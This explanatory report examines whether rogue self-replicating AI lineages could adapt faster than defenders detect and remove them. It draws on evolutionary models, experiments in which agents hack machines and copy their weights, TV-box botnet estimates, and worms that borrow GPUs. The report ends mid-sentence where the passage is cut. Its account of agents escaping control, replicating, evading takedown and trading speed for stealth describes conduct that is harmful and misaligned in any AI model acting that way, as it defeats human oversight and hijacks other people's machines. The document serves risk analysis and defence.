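# How fast rogue AI lineages could adapt, compared with human detection, patching and takedown

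## What is being compared, and when does speed of adaptation matter?

An AI agent is a program that pairs a trained model, usually a large language model, with a scaffold, which is the code, prompts, tools and stored notes that let the model act on a computer over many steps. A rogue AI lineage is an agent running outside human control, together with the copies descended from it. Unlike an ordinary runaway program, a rogue lineage would face people trying to shut it down, and they would probably miss some copies. If the missed copies had traits that helped them escape removal, and passed those traits on to their own copies, the next round of removal would catch fewer of them. Bacteria have become resistant to antibiotics in this way, and insects to pesticides. The question is whether rogue agents could adapt faster than defenders can detect them, fix the weaknesses they use and take them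 down.

In the scenario called rogue replication, an AI agent must first get outside its operator's control and have a model it can run there. It can either take its own trained parameters (its "weights") or use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. It also needs computers powerful enough to run that model, which requires money or the use of other people's machines. It then has to start working copies and keep doing so while companies, cloud providers and police remove them. Failure at any of these steps ends the lineage, so a demonstration of one step is weak evidence that an agent could complete them all.

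### What has happened so far

AI self-replication now works in the laboratory. In May 2026 the security lab Palisade Research reported what it believed to be the first documented case of an AI replicating itself by hacking (The Decoder, *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*). An agent broke into a remote test computer, copied its weights there and started a working replica, which went on to the next machine. In one run, an agent built on Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, left copies in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The success rate of the best models rose from 6% to 81% within a year.

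The test machines had weak defences, though, and the researchers told the agents which machines to attack. Closed models such as Claude and GPT have no access to their own weights, so Palisade had those agents install Qwen instead. Their "offspring" were therefore a different model and did not inherit whatever was distinctive in the parent's weights.

Agents have also got loose outside the laboratory. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets (Hindustan Times, *‘Significant loss of control’*). *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) uses that attack as its running example and sorts rogue activity into breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. The first two have happened, but on 9 October Sourbut still considered the other two hypothetical,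 though perhaps near.

No self-sustaining rogue AI population was known as of late November 2026. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts for secretly copying outgoing email but never ran them, an incident Hindustan Times also covers. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in September that a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked machines) within 6 to 12 months. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* discusses his warning alongside the November outages at Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration and JPMorgan Chase, which some people blamed on AI. The explanations on record are a network-capacity problem, a router installation and a software bug.

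### Selection among a hundred agents

There is no population of rogue agents to observe, so the argument has to start from theory, and a small invented example illustrates most of it. In the example, 90 of 100 rogue agents belong to variant A and ten to variant B. The variants differ in a setting that every agent passes on to its copies. Biologists call such differences heritable variation. Defenders deploy a filter that removes 90% of the As and 50% of the Bs, leaving nine As and five Bs.

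The filter has removed 86 of the 100 agents, but it has also raised B's share of the population from 10% to 36%. This change in shares is selection, which can happen without the Bs trying to survive or the defenders meaning to favour them.

A variant's fitness is the expected number of working descendants it leaves in given conditions. Suppose each survivor starts *m* working copies and then stops. A's fitness is then 0.1*m* and B's is 0.5*m*. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) takes from biology the rule that a variant's share in the next round is its current share times its fitness, divided by the population's average fitness. The *m* cancels, so however fast the agents copy, the odds of B against A rise fivefold per round, from 1:9 to 5:9, then 25:9, then 125:9. (The selection coefficient, B's relative advantage, is 5 − 1 = 4 per round.) The same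 filter removes 86% of the population in the first round, then 76%, 61% and 53% in the next three. The removal rate can never fall below 50%, because the filter removes half of even a population made up entirely of Bs.

How quickly a filter becomes less effective depends on how much the agents differ in fitness. Harris derives a version of Fisher's 1930 fundamental theorem, under which average fitness rises each round by the variance in fitness divided by average fitness, provided copies are exact. Here the average survival rate is 0.14 and the variance is 0.0144, so survival should rise by about 0.103, to 24%, which matches the counts. Once nearly every agent is a B, the variance is close to zero, and average survival can barely rise until a new variant appears.

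All of this depends on inheritance. Suppose the five Bs survived because of the machines they happened to run on, and their copies landed on machines at random. Nine-tenths of the next generation would again be vulnerable, and the filter would remove 86% of each generation. The population would not adapt, even though selection acted in every round.

Real agents might also rewrite their copies, in which case the biological theorem no longer applies. In organisms, most mutations are harmful and selection counteracts them. An AI that designs its successor makes large, directed changes, and Harris proves that in his model fitness need not rise and can even fall towards zero. Fitness does converge on the highest reachable value if it has an upper limit and every program keeps some minimum chance of founding a line of descendants just like itself. An agent that only copies its own files comes close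 to meeting the second condition. But Harris models AI development under human management, where people decide which programs get computing time. His model leaves out how AIs adjust to what humans do, which is a large part of the problem for a rogue lineage.

### Two races

Whether the population in the example survives is a separate question from which variant comes to dominate it. The table follows the same 100 agents under the same filter for three values of *m*. The figures are averages, rounded to whole agents.

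| Round | B's share | 1.5 copies per survivor | 3 copies per survivor | 12 copies per survivor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 36% | 21 | 42 | 168 |
| 2 | 74% | 8 | 31 | 490 |
| 3 | 93% | 5 | 36 | 2,316 |
| 6 | 99.9% | 2 | 114 | about 467,000 |

The first race is between copying and removal. Its outcome depends on the net reproduction number, R, which is the average number of working copies that one agent leaves before defenders remove it or it stops. The population grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when R is below 1. With 1.5 copies per survivor, R is 0.15 for variant A and 0.75 for variant B. B almost completely replaces A, but only two agents are left by the sixth round. A population like this shrinks however quickly its make-up changes, and it may die out before defenders need to devise a second filter.

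At 12 copies per survivor, by contrast, even the vulnerable variant A has an R of 1.2, so the population grows without adapting. Defenders lose because they lack the capacity to remove enough copies.

Adaptation decides the outcome only in the middle column. There, variant A has an R of 0.3 and variant B has an R of 1.5, so the population falls to 31 agents and then recovers as B multiplies. Without inheritance, the same population falls from 100 to 42 to 18 to 7. Adaptation makes this difference only when the common variant cannot sustain itself under the countermeasure and another variant, either already present or arriving in time, can.

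So far the filter has stayed the same. In practice people would examine the Bs and build a filter that catches them too, which starts the second race, between new variants and responses to them. The defenders' pace is set by the countermeasure cycle, which is the time from a new variant's appearance to a working response, including detection, diagnosis, developing a fix, testing and deployment. The lineage's pace depends on how often copying or rewriting produces a variant that the current response misses.

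The two races interact. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a population doubles every two days and that each new response removes 90% of it, with the remaining tenth always a variant that the response misses. If responses come every ten days, the population grows 32-fold between them and then loses nine-tenths, so it ends each cycle 3.2 times larger. If they come every five days, it grows less than sixfold between them and shrinks by over 40% per cycle. The break-even interval is 6.6 days. Halving the doubling time would halve that interval, while removing 99% of the population each time would double it, so a more thorough response can make up for a slower one. This example favors the lineage by assuming that an escaping variant is always ready. If variants arrive more slowly than responses, each response stays effective for a while, and the survivors of the previous one may die out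 before a new variant appears.

### Does evolution apply to AI at all?

In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher, warned in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) that current trends may soon produce AI systems whose parts and learning rules can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. Their paper, *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without such control.

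The philosopher Maarten Boudry had drawn nearly the same distinction in earlier work with Simon Friederich, using the terms domestication and ferality. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry accepts the distinction but denies that AI is anywhere near the dangerous side of it. Quillette published an edited version of the essay as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), and a condensed version became his July PNAS commentary, "Domesticated, not feral".

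The Darwin Gödel Machine is a research system that picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version and tests the result. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards the ecosystem scenario. Boudry replies that the system chooses which agents to modify mainly by their scores on two sets of programming tasks, which people selected. He contrasts it with Tierra, an older experiment in which small programs competed for memory and processing time in a sealed environment, with no outside judge. Parasites evolved there, followed by parasites of those parasites.

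The paper objects that control is already dispersed, since anyone can copy and alter an open-weight model, and users, competitors and criminals all favour different traits. Boudry regards this as still breeding, only by many breeders, which is how farmers produced medieval crops. A criminal who selects for offensive ability is a human acting on bad intentions, not a case of blind selection. This seems right as a matter of definition, but it is less comforting than it sounds, because a trait that a criminal bred on purpose would be just as heritable after the AI escaped.

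Another objection is that breeding AI for cognitive ability narrows the gap in ability between humans and AI that control depends on, whereas breeding cattle for milk does not make them harder to control. Boudry replies that chess programs have long outplayed every grandmaster and are no harder to manage. Chess programs are a poor comparison here, since they do not act on other people's computers. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, also argue that people will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and that behavioural tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, grants this but says it is normal for breeders, who knew nothing of genetics for millennia.

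The two sides disagree less about the facts than their titles suggest. Müller and colleagues cite self-replication experiments, including Palisade's, as a sign that the threat is near, but concede that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution". Boudry endorses their proposed ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He also thinks it plausible that some AI will eventually go feral, by accident or malice. He accepts their comparison with antibiotics, and expects that any attempt to eradicate such an AI would select for copies that are better at evading control. But he rejects the claims that feral AI is imminent and that it would end in catastrophe.

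A lineage that can copy itself may still be unable to evolve. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking an agent system for five properties: it can start new instances by itself; its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one instance to the next; something alters them; some pressure favours certain versions; and it has access to an environment such as a browser or cloud account. Palisade's agents plainly could start new instances and had access to an environment. The experiment did not test whether useful differences arose and spread along the chain, which is what a defender would most need to know.

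Much of Boudry's case concerns a drive for dominance or self-preservation, which he argues would have to come from a programmer or from blind selection over thousands of generations (millions, in the later essay). Resistance to a particular filter, the trait at issue here, requires far less. In the example above, it spread through nine-tenths of the population in three rounds, among agents with no drives at all, because the variant already existed. Boudry's numbers do matter for traits that must be built up step by step. How long that takes depends on the generation time, the average time between an agent starting to run and its copies starting to run. At one generation an hour, a thousand generations take six weeks and a million take 114 years. According to a summary of the paper from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, AI would probably not need so many generations, because evolvable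 AI is expected to pass on traits acquired during use and to improve by design, without waiting for lucky mutations.

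## How long does a self-copying AI agent take to produce another?

In Palisade's laboratory test, each agent in the chain took about 54 minutes to produce the next. Anthropic expects a population of self-copying AIs on cheap household devices to take days to double. Most of the difference comes from the hardware. Neither figure covers everything an agent would have to do outside a laboratory.

The generation time, T, turns the net reproduction number, R, into a rate of growth. Suppose every agent leaves R copies after a time T. The population then multiplies by R in each period T. If it grows steadily at a rate r, it also multiplies by e^(rT) in that period, so the two must be equal, which gives

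r = ln(R) / T

where ln is the natural logarithm. The doubling time is ln(2)/r, or about 0.69/r. A lineage with an R of 3 and a generation time of one day doubles in about 15 hours. A lineage with an R of only 1.1 but a generation time of one hour doubles in about seven, and after a day it is almost ten times its original size. When R is below 1, r is negative and a short generation time only speeds up the decline. With an R of 0.9 and hourly generations, the population halves every six and a half hours.

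The formula is exact only if all of an agent's copies start at the same moment. A real agent would probably make them one after another. Suppose it makes a copy every 54 minutes and defenders remove it just after the second. R is 2 and the average wait for a copy is 81 minutes, so the formula gives a doubling time of 81 minutes. The true figure is 78, because the first copy starts replicating 54 minutes before the second. If nobody removes the agents, R has no upper limit and the formula can't be used, but the population doubles every 54 minutes.

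A lineage that copies itself quickly does not necessarily adapt quickly. An agent only has to move files and start a model to make an exact copy, but to make a better one it has to change something and test whether the change helps. That can take many attempts when success depends partly on luck. Suppose new instructions raise the success rate of copying attempts from 33% to 50%. An experimenter would need about 136 attempts with each version of the instructions to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. A single agent making one attempt every 54 minutes would need about ten days, while a few hundred agents working in parallel and pooling their results would need about an hour.

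Agents need not test versions against each other on purpose, since the better version will leave more copies anyway. The time it takes to make an exact copy determines how fast an existing variant spreads. But once defenders can counter the existing variants, the lineage can adapt only as fast as it makes and tests new ones. That takes even longer if each new version requires retraining the model.

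### Under an hour on data-centre hardware

Palisade's timed run used four rented machines, each with a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs large models. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, gave an agent on the first machine one instruction and did not intervene again. The agent ran on Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, and each agent passed the same instruction to the copy it made. Making three copies took 2 hours 41 minutes, an average of just under 54 minutes each, which is within the paper's general range of 30 to 60 minutes per replication. The researchers then stopped the chain while the last copy was still working.

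If every agent kept copying at this pace, never failed and never ran out of machines, one agent would become about 11,000 in twelve hours.

Most attempts failed, though. The team also ran the experiment many times on simulated machines. The table shows the results against the first target, excluding runs in which the model refused the task. In the Claude rows, the working copy is a Qwen model.

| Model | Runs | Took full control of the target | Left a working copy |
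|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 97% | 81% |

GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 left no working copies, and GPT-5.4 left one in 33% of its runs.

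Breaking in was the easy part for the Claude models. Opus 4 took control of the target in all 36 runs but left only two working copies, so all the improvement since then has come from moving the model and getting it to run. The Qwen agents tended to fail at that stage for reasons that look fixable. Either a transfer timed out or they ran out of context, the amount of text a model can take into account at once.

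Failed attempts slow growth a great deal. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in copying itself a third of the time. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, its population would double every 2.2 hours instead of every 54 minutes, and one agent would become about 47 in twelve hours instead of 11,000. Each agent would need 2.7 hours on average to make one copy, so the population would grow only if the average agent survived longer than that. Air and colleagues compare the copying times with the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intrusion, according to the security firm Mandiant.

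A worm that often fails can still spread if it keeps trying. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes a worm agent that completed a full attack only about 37% of the time, but quotes its developers calling it resilient.

Counting refusals would lower the success rates further. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of 124 runs at the first step and 327 of 421 at the third. Only about 1% of all third-step runs, including refusals, produced a working copy. A rogue lineage might not refuse, because fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training and every copy would inherit the altered weights.

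For this equipment, 54 minutes is closer to a minimum than to a forecast. In RepliBench, a 2025 set of replication tests, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues divide the task into four parts: obtaining resources, taking the model's weights, setting them up on new computers and staying there for long periods. They found that models could already do many of the components but did not yet pose a credible threat. Palisade timed taking the weights, setting them up and an easy version of obtaining resources. It chose weakly defended targets for the agent, stored login details where the agent could find them and made sure that each target had a suitable GPU.

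Few internet-facing servers have such GPUs, and Air and colleagues expect the search for reachable, vulnerable ones to be the main bottleneck. If the search took a day, a generation would last about 25 hours, and halving the copying time would shorten it by less than 2%. Growth would also slow as the machines ran out. A population that doubled every 54 minutes would use up 10,000 suitable machines in about twelve hours, after which its copying speed would hardly matter.

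An agent could rent machines instead of hijacking them. A GPU that can run Qwen3.6-27B costs $1 to $2 an hour, so each copy would have to earn $24 to $48 a day to keep running.

Moving the weights also takes time. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B occupies about 119 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in 16 minutes. A home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second needs more than 13 hours. Cybersecurity experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* expect transfers of this size to look suspicious on a monitored company network. An agent that sent its weights more slowly to attract less attention would lengthen its generation time. Anthropic sees the same trade-off between stealth and speed, according to TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*.

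### Days on a TV box

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, linked 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, a plentiful and badly protected type of hardware that costs about $55 per box. Running Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B across all of them, the team got 0.39 tokens per second, or about one token (a word or part of a word) every two and a half seconds. The team published its results on 12 October 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* covers them in detail.

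Setting up a model on an unfamiliar machine means writing commands, reading error messages and trying again. If this takes 100,000 tokens, it would last about 71 hours, or three days, at 0.39 tokens per second. Anthropic's estimate for this model on TV boxes is 71 to 150 hours, so the assumed workload is at the optimistic end. For a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, the estimate is 28 to 51 hours.

These hours cover only the set-up. Finding a device, getting into it and sending the weights would take more time. NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* quotes the researchers William Zhou and Daniel Freeman as expecting "a doubling time of days". Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* says roughly a day, but the researchers' own words and the set-up estimates both suggest it would take longer.

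No model has yet copied itself across such devices. In a test of spreading, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, tried to reach eight emulated Android devices, each with an interface deliberately left open. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. But GLM-5.2 is over a terabyte in size and ran on a separate server throughout, and it installed the far smaller Llama 3.1 8B on each device it reached. In a separate test, Qwen3.5-9B got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware, from small hobbyist boards to server chips.

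No other open-weight model in the test finished the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it, although Reuters reports in The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* that models stronger than GLM-5.2 could also finish it. The models that can complete the process are therefore all too big for the devices. Anthropic projects from past progress that a model with around 30 billion parameters, small enough to fit, could complete it by the end of 2026. Chris Canal, head of the AI evaluation company EquiStamp, told Engadget in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that he would have guessed the summer of 2027.

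A capable small model would still be slow. Anthropic used Kimwolf, a botnet that infected more than two million devices at its peak, as a yardstick for scale. A fleet of that size could hold about 133,000 instances of the Gemma model, at 15 devices each. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices at 28 hours apiece would take some 6,300 years of agent time, and finds the threat unimpressive partly for that reason. The arithmetic is right, but a growing population would share the work. If the population doubled every three days and lost no copies, one instance would become 133,000 in about seven weeks.

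At the end of those seven weeks, all 133,000 instances together would have about as much computing power as 40 H100s, a previous generation of data-centre GPU. A lineage like this could be very hard to remove completely and still have little capacity to work out how to get past new defences.

In the same study, the team let instances of Qwen3.5-9B leave notes for their successors about setting up a model. Digital Trends reports that the success rate had risen from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation. A Czech account, volny.centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, gives the later rate as a range, 61% to 84%. These notes are heritable variation, and they improved a step in replication without any change to the weights. At 28 to 51 hours per set-up, five generations on TV boxes would take about six to eleven days. However, the test measured skill at installation, and no defender was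 trying to stop the agents.

Some security experts thought Anthropic had overstated the problem. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reports that Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the paper interesting but saw "vendor exaggeration" in it. He did not think that running a small model on cheap TV hardware amounted to a security crisis. He objected to the urgency and did not dispute the timings, but those are weak too. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) reports that Anthropic called its estimate of speed and reach rough because it relied on one type of gadget and one past botnet, and that the computer scientist Varun Chandrasekaran noted that nobody had independently verified the work.

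Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who has studied worms and botnets since the early 2000s, had more technical objections. He told Engadget that the break-in was trivial and the network was emulated. He also said that splitting one model across many devices is "not full propagation", because no device receives a complete working copy. He expects a real AI botnet to put a small coordination program on each device and send it instructions from elsewhere in the network.

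If Bailey is right, the small program and the running models in such a botnet would have different generation times. The program could spread about as fast as ordinary malware, while the number of running models grew much more slowly, since each new one would need 15 devices and days of set-up. Counting infected devices would then overstate how many agents there were.

Bailey also argues that an AI botnet would have to retrain its models to change its behaviour as some existing worms do, and Anthropic did not attempt retraining. That requirement is too strict for the question here, because a change in notes, prompts or code can also alter what an agent does, and the notes experiment shows that its successors can inherit such a change.

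### Borrowed processors and outside models

A lineage can avoid some of these delays if most of its members do not run a model themselves. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, University of Toronto, June 2026) describes a worm that works out its attack for each machine as it goes. Older worms such as WannaCry relied on vulnerabilities their makers had chosen in advance, so patching those vulnerabilities could halt them. The team tested the new worm on an isolated network and withheld some details that could help attackers.

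According to the researchers' overview at CleverHans, the worm uses a language model small enough for a single GPU and spreads through a mix of servers, workstations and household-type devices. Compromised machines that are too weak to run the model send their prompts to compromised machines with GPUs. A weak machine can therefore join without receiving the weights or running the model slowly on its own hardware, which makes suitable hosts much more plentiful.

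The GPU machines become the bottleneck instead. Each weak machine adds to their load, so if the worm captures hundreds of weak machines for every GPU, answers arrive more slowly and the worm spreads more slowly. Removing one GPU machine would also disable every machine that depended on it, unless those machines could switch to another.

An agent could go further and keep no model of its own. An Alignment Forum essay, *personality self replicators*, considers agents like those built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework in which a few text files define the agent and it runs on an outside language model. Such an agent would only have to copy the text files, which takes seconds, and any edits to them would pass to its copies just as easily. Its generation time would depend mostly on how long it took to find somewhere to run and a way to pay for the model. Unlike the other kinds of replicator,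 this one depends on a model supplier that can close its accounts, provided the supplier can tell them apart from ordinary customers' accounts.

### Generation times compared

Only the GPU row below gives timings for complete copies, and the researchers supplied the targets for those. The TV-box rows give Anthropic's estimates of set-up time alone.

| Type of replicator | Time to produce another | Main limits | Source |
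|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional worm with no AI model | Seconds, when the target is as expected | Supply of machines with the right weakness | Tom's Hardware |
| Agent that copies text files and uses an outside model | Seconds for the files, plus the time to find a host and model access | Money and accounts; the provider can cut it off | *personality self replicators* |
| Agent that copies its weights to GPU machines | 30 to 60 minutes | Scarcity of suitable machines; weight transfer | Air and colleagues |
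| Worm whose weak machines borrow a GPU | Varies with the load on the GPU machines | Number and survival of captured GPUs | CleverHans |
| 9-billion-parameter model on TV boxes | 28 to 51 hours | Inference speed; the model's own reliability | Tom's Hardware |
| 26-billion-parameter model split across 15 TV boxes | 71 to 150 hours | Inference speed; 15 devices for every copy | Tom's Hardware |

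## How fast can a population of copies generate useful variation?

A lineage's speed of adaptation depends on its generation time and its mutation supply, NU, which is the number of useful new variants that arise per generation. N is the population size, and U is the chance that a new copy carries a useful variant. If a lineage has 10,000 agents and one new copy in a thousand is better than its parent, ten useful variants arise in each generation.

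Most of them soon disappear. A new variant starts out as a single agent, which may crash or lose its machine before it makes a copy, however good its new trait is. Suppose the population holds steady, so that an ordinary agent leaves one copy on average, while an agent with the new variant leaves 1 + s, with random variation around that average. The variant dies out only if the lines of all its copies die out, so its chance of survival, p, satisfies

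1 − p = e^(−(1+s)p)

When s is small, the solution is close to 2s, the same approximation that Fogle, Nagle and Desai (2008), in *Clonal Interference, Multiple Mutations, and Adaptation in Large Asexual Populations*, use in their simulations. A variant with a 10% advantage therefore has roughly a one-in-five chance of becoming established, meaning common enough that bad luck no longer threatens it. Established variants appear at a rate of 2NUs per generation, and the average wait for one is

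1 / (2NUs) generations.

The table applies the formula to a variant with a 10% advantage (s = 0.1). It uses the 54-minute generation from Palisade's timed run and a three-day generation like the one assumed earlier for TV boxes.

| Copies (N) | Useful variants per copy (U) | Wait in generations | At 54 minutes each | At three days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 27 minutes | 1.5 days |
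| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 50 | 45 hours | 5 months |
| 100 | 0.00001 | 5,000 | 6 months | 41 years |

The factor of 2 depends on how reproduction works. *Beneficial Mutation-Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage on Positive Selection* (Desai and Fisher, 2007) uses a factor of 1 in its own model and cites 2.8 for cells that divide in two. The rule also fails for large advantages. In the earlier filter example, where half of the Bs survived and each survivor made three copies, a single B would found a lasting line about 38% of the time.

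These details matter far less than U, which could differ by orders of magnitude between lineages. U also depends on the defence, because a change is useful only if it helps under the conditions the agents face. There is no wait if a suitable variant already exists when the defence arrives, as in the filter example.

### Clonal interference

An established variant takes about ln(Ns)/s generations to make up a large part of the population, according to Desai and Fisher. That is 69 generations for the 10,000 agents in the table's first row, and in that time about 140 other useful variants become established. If agents inherit only from their parent, two improvements that arose in different lines cannot end up in the same agent. The lines then compete, which biologists call clonal interference, and most of the improvements disappear with the lines that lose.

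In laboratory populations, many mutations spread and then decline. *Whole Genome, Whole Population Sequencing* follows mutations through three evolution experiments, in which 63% of the identified mutations became rarer after reaching a peak, and more than half of those were extinct by the end. Even a successful mutation can take hundreds of generations to spread. *Identification and dynamics of a beneficial mutation in a long-term evolution experiment* describes one in the bacterium *E. coli*. None of the 51 clones sampled at generation 500 carried it, but 45% of the sample did at generation 1,000 and 97% at generation 1,500.

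Gerrish and Lenski analysed one form of this competition in 1998. A moderately useful mutation begins to spread, but a stronger one arises in an individual without the first mutation and overtakes it. This interference most often prevents small improvements from spreading. Fogle and colleagues confirmed in simulations that it suppresses small improvements, though less than the 1998 analysis predicts, presumably because some of them spread together with larger ones.

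Desai and Fisher added the effect of several mutations building up in one line. An individual that already has one useful mutation can acquire a second before the first has taken over, and its descendants then outgrow both the original population and the single mutants. In a large population, later generations descend from the few fittest individuals. A useful mutation in any other individual is usually lost because its line dies out, and extra members mostly belong to lines that will die out too.

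This changes how speed depends on population size. When useful variants are rare, each one spreads before the next appears, and average fitness rises by about 2NUs² per generation, so twice as many copies adapt twice as fast. When they are common, Desai and Fisher's rough estimate is

2s² ln(Ns) / (ln(s/U))²

which rises only with the logarithm of N. For the 10,000 agents above, the first formula would give two 10% improvements per generation. The second gives one every 15 generations. A population of a million would get one every nine, so a hundred times as many machines would make adaptation about 1.7 times as fast.

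If U starts at 0.0001, raising it tenfold makes these 10,000 agents adapt 2.25 times as fast, whereas a population ten times as large would adapt only 1.33 times as fast. A large rogue lineage would therefore gain more from better ways of changing its copies than from more machines.

According to *Population Genetics and Evolution* (2018), experiments that vary N and U agree with these predictions only qualitatively. The assumption of a constant supply of equally good mutations also does not fit long-term experiments, in which gains do not keep accumulating at a steady rate.

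### Pooling improvements

Sex reduces interference between useful mutations. According to *Statistical Physics of Biological Evolution* (2012), two individuals with different useful mutations can mate and have offspring that carry both, so neither mutation has to displace the other.

AI agents could do this without reproducing. An agent that finds a better way to set up a model can write it down, and any agent that reads the note can add it to what it already knows. If the 10,000 agents in the example could pool every established improvement, they would again gain two per generation, about 30 times as many as when their lines compete.

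Agents under human control already work this way. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, describe OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of a proposed resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. By OpenAI's account, roughly 10,000 agents tried different approaches at the same time, shared intermediate findings, built on the promising ones and reached a proposed solution in about 88 hours.

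The agents in that system could reliably recognise a good result by checking their mathematics in the proof-checking language Lean. Rogue agents sharing tips on staying online would have no comparable check. Suppose a tip raises the success rate of copying from 33% to 37%, a 10% relative advantage. An experimenter would need about 3,200 attempts with each version to detect that difference, by the same calculation that gave 136 attempts per version for the jump from 33% to 50%. Without testing on that scale, agents would pass on useless and harmful tips along with good ones. Improvements may also interfere with each other when combined. To pool improvements, the lineages would need a communication channel. Defenders could find and cut it, and the lineages would then be competing again.

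### What varies when a language model copies itself

Copying a model's weights exactly produces no variation, so U is zero and a larger population doesn't help. A lineage would need another way of reproducing to give selection variants to act on. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) compares five alternatives and tests three of them.

| What the copy inherits | Where variation comes from | Cost of a copy | Result |
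|---|---|---|---|
| The exact weights | Nowhere | Copying a file | Replicates but cannot evolve |
| A program that trains a new model from scratch | Errors as the parent writes out the program | Training a small model | Selection improves it, but most errors are fatal |
| Randomly altered weights | The alterations | Copying a file | Collapses, freezes or improves slightly and stalls |
| A program, plus knowledge taught by the parent | Errors as the parent writes out the program | Billions of tokens and days of GPU time | Program survives almost intact, knowledge only in part |
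| The weights and a set of training texts | Changes to the texts | One round of fine-tuning | Untested |

In the simplest experiment, a model with about 1.2 million parameters had memorised a short program. When prompted, it wrote the program out, and running the program trained a new model to do the same. Hintze followed one line for three generations and sampled 20 offspring in each. Of the 60, 43 were exact copies and the other 17 contained errors, all of them fatal. None of the mutations was useful, because almost any random change to computer code breaks something.

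Hintze then built a version with 48 lines that could change without breaking the program. These lines set features such as the model's size and learning rate. He started a population of 100 from a program that was deliberately poor at copying itself. Only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. After 16 generations, the figure was 92%. Two mutations accounted for the change, and both had spread to every surviving member. Selection had made copying more accurate, which left less variation for later.

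In organisms, this tendency stops short of zero, because perfect accuracy takes too many resources and chance interferes. Software has no such limit. In another experiment, each model ran a program that copied its weights with random changes, and selection rewarded skill at a small task of catching and avoiding falling blocks. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. Average accuracy on the task rose only from 50% to between 57% and 60%. At the highest rate, most populations died out as harmful changes accumulated, but 12 survived because they stopped mutating. In each of those, a two-character error had turned the line of code that made the changes into a comment, which the computer ignores. A model with this error never had broken offspring, so its descendants took over. When Hintze ran 80 more populations in which exact copies did not count,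 all 80 died out.

The same block-catching task was easy for a lineage whose program varied only the 64 letters that controlled play and left the copying code mostly alone. The lineage played perfectly after 107 steps, which took 75 minutes on one GPU. The location of the changes mattered because random changes to the copying code mostly killed the offspring.

It's hard to say how much of this applies to a capable agent. Hintze's evolving models had at most 1.2 million parameters, about 1/20,000 the size of the model Palisade timed, and their changes were random errors. Their task also never changed. Against defenders who keep deploying new filters, a lineage that had stopped varying would do well between filters, but the next one might wipe it out. Still, the result undercuts the assumption that a self-copying AI must go on evolving, because selection can stop evolution when exact copying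 is easy and conditions are stable.

Hintze sees copying the weights and fine-tuning the copy on inherited texts as a solution, but he did not test it. Changing notes or prompts requires no training.

### Evolving nothing but prompts

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) aimed to add data to the debate between Müller and Boudry. Their market had 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of every task. In each of 25 rounds, agents earned money by answering an arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. When an agent went bankrupt, Sonnet 4.6 wrote a revised version of the prompt used by one of the five most profitable survivors, and an agent with the revised prompt took the vacant place. Neither the agents nor the model that revised the prompts was told what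 the market rewarded.

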